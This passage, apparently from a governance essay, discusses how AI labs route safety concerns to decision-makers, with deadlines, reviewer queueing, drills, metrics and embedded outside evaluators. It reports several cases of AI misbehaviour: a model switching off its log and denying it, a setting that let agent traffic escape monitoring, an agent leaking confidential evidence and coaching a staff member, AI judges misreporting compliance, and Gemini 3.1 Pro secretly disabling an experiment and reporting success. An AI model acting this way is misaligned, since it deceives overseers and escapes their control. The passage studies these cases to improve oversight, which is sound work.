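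Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rules move discretion to whoever defines and checks the trigger. Someone outside the product teams should therefore approve the list of triggers and add to it after each surprise. Staff also need a way to send the safety reviewer anything the list has missed.

For those other concerns, the lab needs a deadline. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a time limit at each step of a short ladder, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent outside body. Unlike that ladder, a management chain gets longer as the lab grows. If each manager has two working days to respond, a neglected concern takes six working days to get past three managers and ten to get past five. One deadline for the whole chain avoids this. If nobody has resolved the concern and answered the evaluator within two working days, it goes to the safety reviewer, even if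 it hasn't reached every manager.

The deadline can start only when somebody records the concern, so a remark in a weekly meeting isn't enough. Recording it has to be quick, because people report less when each report takes effort. A sentence and a link to the test log would do. Both stay at the top of every later version, and managers can add comments below but can't edit the original. A vice-president would then see a manager's comment, "one item open", directly beneath "In 3 of 40 runs the model switched off its log and said it hadn't".

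The safety reviewer can delay a release for up to five working days on his own authority, which should be long enough to repeat most tests. A longer delay needs approval from the chief executive or the board. Whoever makes the decision then tells the evaluator how they understood her result, what they decided and why, and what evidence would change their mind.

### The same finding at 500 people and at 5,000

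In the lab of 500, there are two managers between the evaluator and the chief executive. She records her finding on Monday morning, and the safety reviewer, who has met her several times, reads it before lunch. He copies in her team lead and the head of evaluations. Two engineers repeat the test 400 times, and the model misreports its log in 30 of those runs. On Thursday the safety reviewer delays the release and tells the chief executive in person. The evaluator gets her answer on Friday.

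In a small lab, much of this could happen without a formal path, since she might tell a founder over lunch. The rules matter most there when the founder is away or the person with the finding joined last month.

In the lab of 5,000, the chain has a third manager, and nobody in the safety function has heard of the evaluator. The trigger still sends her finding directly to a reviewer. But he has other findings waiting and doesn't know whether her tests are reliable, so he needs a record of how often each test has flagged a harmless model. He also can't remember every odd result, as a reviewer in the smaller lab might, so he needs a way to search for other teams that have caught the same model misreporting its work.

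| | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Managers between the evaluator and the chief executive | 2 | 3 |
| Steps to someone who can delay the release | 1 | 1 |
| Who reads the finding | One reviewer, with a deputy for absences | Whichever reviewer is on duty |
| How the reviewer judges her test | He knows her or asks a colleague | He checks the test's record of false alarms |
| How he links it to similar results | From memory | By searching the original reports |
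| How the chief executive hears | In person | On one page, with the original sentence at the top |

### The parts that have to grow

Suppose a tenth of all concerns reach the safety function, and staff raise one each a year. A lab of 500 would then send it 50 a year. If each takes two days to review and a reviewer has 200 days a year for this work, one reviewer is busy half the time. For concerns that arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

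wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *t* is the average time a review takes and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that is already taken up. The wait grows much faster than the lab does:

| Staff | Share of the reviewer's time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 2 days |
| 750 | 75% | 6 days |
| 900 | 90% | 18 days |
| 1,000 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

The average wait for review passes ten days at about 830 staff. A lab of 500 growing at Anthropic's recent rate would reach that size in just over six months, and its reviewer would still have a sixth of his time free. Urgent findings should jump the queue, but somebody has to read every finding to know which ones are urgent.

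A lab of 5,000 people would raise 500 concerns a year. Five reviewers would be fully occupied and never catch up, but six would keep the average wait to a little over one day, because any free reviewer could take the next concern. Sharing the work this way would help less if only one reviewer understood cybersecurity and only one understood biology.

The review load grows with the pace of model training as well as with headcount, so a lab with enough reviewers for its staff could still fall behind if it starts training models faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They call unresolved findings carried into the next generation "review debt".

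New managers need training too, but a lecture probably won't achieve much, given that the workshop for anaesthetists failed to make them speak up. In a more practical exercise, each new manager would read ten old concerns, including a few that turned out to matter, and write the message they would send to their own boss about each. A trainer could then compare each message with the original concern to see who turns "misreported its log" into "some anomalies". Nobody knows whether managers would do better afterwards.

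A lab could test the path by sending practice concerns through it. An evaluator agrees to give her team lead an invented finding as though it were real. One person outside the management chain also knows it is invented, and reveals this when the finding reaches someone who can delay a release or when the deadline passes. The lab then records how many practice concerns arrived, how long they took, and whether the main facts were still accurate. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 18 out of 20 arrive, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

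These exercises might lead a manager to dismiss a real warning as a drill. In a lab of 5,000 people with 50 serious concerns a year, 20 practice concerns would make up two in every seven that looked serious. In a lab of 500 with 5 serious concerns a year, the same 20 would outnumber the real ones four to one. The smaller lab would do better to ask staff which concerns they raised last quarter and trace what happened to each.

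A lab growing from 500 to 5,000 people would repeat the test at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. At Anthropic's recent pace of growth, it would run a test every eight and a half months, and about half the staff would have joined since the previous one. With annual tests, the lab would grow to more than two and a half times its size between tests.

### What to measure, and how people could cheat

Because the number of concerns raised says little about how many people withheld, these four measures would tell a lab more:

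| Measure | How someone could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival: the share of practice or traced concerns that reach someone who can delay a release, with the main facts intact | Choose obvious cases, or tip off the managers | Someone outside the lab chooses the cases |
| Delay: the time from first telling a manager to getting a reasoned answer, for the slowest tenth as well as the average | Start the clock late, or send an empty answer quickly | Ask the person who raised the concern for both dates, and whether the answer gave reasons |
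| Effect: the share of decisions that changed after a concern | Count trivial changes | An outsider reads a random sample |
| Silence: the share of staff who say anonymously that they know of a serious danger nobody has passed to someone able to act | Press teams to answer no, or leave out contractors | An outside body runs the survey |

The third comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who think changed decisions reveal more about control than the number of times somebody stopped the work. Frequent stops could mean either that reviewers are alert or that teams are careless. They also warn that a badly designed measure can lead a surgeon to keep his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. Similarly, a safety reviewer whose bonus depended on avoiding needless delays could earn it by never delaying anything.

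### Evaluators placed inside labs

An outsider can hear what staff won't tell their managers, and has no launch date to meet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts to put outsiders inside labs. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it escaped monitoring. Anthropic fixed another fault, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but they couldn't question the model involved.

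Both arrangements were short. In October METR began a longer one, with access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories. The limit on redactions matters because Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the assessment of AI research that METR published in November, and did so heavily.

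OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Evaluators with enough access could check the escalation path directly by picking 30 closed concerns at random and comparing each original with what the decision-maker received. If managers had garbled a tenth of all concerns, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one garbled concern. The sample would miss concerns that nobody recorded, so the evaluators would also need to talk to staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that people may censor themselves when an outsider is in the room, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

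What happens to the evaluators' own findings is less settled. Charnock and colleagues recommend a tiered escalation:

1. A named senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and answers for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.
3. In exceptional cases, when the company's own governance has failed, they go to a government body.

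They expect the last step to be hard to establish while labs take part voluntarily, and they do not specify what should trigger each step. One possible answer, based on the internal path, is that a concern is unresolved if the deadline passes without a reasoned reply, and serious if it meets a written trigger and the company plans to go ahead anyway. Without a definition like this, the senior employee at the first step decides whether a complaint about his own response should go to the board.

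The other disagreement is over how much power evaluators should have. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for independence, full editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, and openness about methods and access. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this still describes an auditor, and they want a supervisor paid from a pooled fund, with authority to stop a short list of actions such as releasing a model above a stated capability. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also expects evaluators to achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A supervisor with the power to stop an action may still not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest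 power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Even an outsider with no power to stop anything would be useful to the evaluator. If her managers played down her finding, she could show the original to the outsider, whose published report they couldn't rewrite.

### AI agents that raise, filter or ignore warnings

AI agents now do much of the work at these labs, so an agent may be the first to notice a problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand a known attack with 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed with 15.

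The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) revealed that the leader Atlas defied was a simulated Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Atlas raised its concern with the evaluations lead, then the team lead, then the company's leaders, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted this at first. After the launch, the evaluations lead resigned and the folder with the older test disappeared, and Atlas tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the message, Atlas gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, set out her options and helped her word a question to researchers at other labs.

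Atlas's early steps are the ones a person should take in a good escalation path. The later ones worried Lynch, who asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had ordered. A sceptic told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to reach a particular outcome, and Lynch and colleagues say they were looking for failures. In 260 runs across 13 models, the model itself sent confidential information outside in only 9, though the researchers could not reliably count how often a model coached a person to do it.

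A lab could let AI agents record concerns with the safety reviewer on the same terms as staff. Each agent would have a named human owner and no permission to contact outsiders. The lab would need to merge duplicates, or a thousand copies of one agent could bury everyone else's concerns. It could also keep the original evidence where nobody can delete it, which would remove one of the things that made the fictional leaders look guilty.

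AI agents that summarise or sort concerns are in the same position as middle managers and can also filter what they pass on. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86% of 90 attempts. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 17%.

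Judges from other developers were wrong far less often, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers to 7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer. By analogy, a lab that uses an AI to sort warnings should give it precise definitions and a way to decline, and should not tell it that a high rating will delay a release.

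In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled a training experiment it objected to, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files. A release check should therefore include direct questions, such as "Did any model alter or disable a log?", as well as a request for a summary.

Agents can also miss things without any such motive. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident among them only after gathering material for METR.

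Teams of agents have a different weakness, similar to the open secrets people keep. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The goals included catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no solution could meet both. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running most versions about 30 times.

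With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Requiring programmers to escalate any safety concern to the manager did not close the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 32.

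Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, so they often never saw the harm, and they were less likely to fix it when they did. An escalation rule can't help if nobody has checked for harm. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less on a second task about recommending news articles. All the models were Claude, so the results may not apply to other models or to human employees. Still, the experiment compared an escalation rule with a safety lead under controlled conditions, which none of the accident investigations could do. A lab that uses teams of agents should name someone to test the whole result rather than rely on each agent to report on its own part.

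### False alarms, rivals, leaks and leaders who go ahead

A trigger that fires after a single bad run will mostly catch broken scripts. Suppose a two-day review costs $4,000 and the harm it might prevent would cost $10 million. By the cost-loss rule, the review is worthwhile if the chance of finding a real danger in time is above 0.04%. Even 100 false alarms in a row would not justify dropping the trigger, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If a delay would cost $1 million, however, the chance has to be above 10%. As with Toyota's cord, the lab should therefore start with the review and stop work only if the problem remains. It should also repair any script that keeps setting off the trigger, before the reviewers stop reading carefully.

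Competition makes even a short delay a disadvantage, and a lab that adopts binding rules alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and ask labs to begin only by publishing who can stop what. Some of the delay is avoidable. If the evaluator ran her test 30 days before the release, five days of checking wouldn't delay it. But labs under pressure also cut testing time, and an escalation path can't make up for a test that starts too late.

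Attaching the original evidence at every level creates a security problem when the finding is, for instance, a new way to break into computers. The lab could let everyone on the route read the sentence describing the danger, but show the technical details only to the reviewer and a few specialists. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for outside evaluators, including company-managed devices, activity logs and limits on taking notes away. Secrecy can also filter out concerns, so the team whose model is in question shouldn't decide who sees the evidence.

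A chief executive can still read "30 of 400" and release the model. She may be right to, if the customers who will use it keep their own logs and the fault can do little harm. The escalation path can require her to write down and sign her reasons before the release, and to send them to the board with the evaluator's original finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have any later review judge her on whether she answered the warning and stated the uncertainty, not on how the release turned out.

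The safety reviewer can delay a manager's release for five days, but only if she can't dismiss him for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore give the power to stop a release to someone who doesn't report to her. That person could also be wrong, so they would need to explain their decisions to somebody too.
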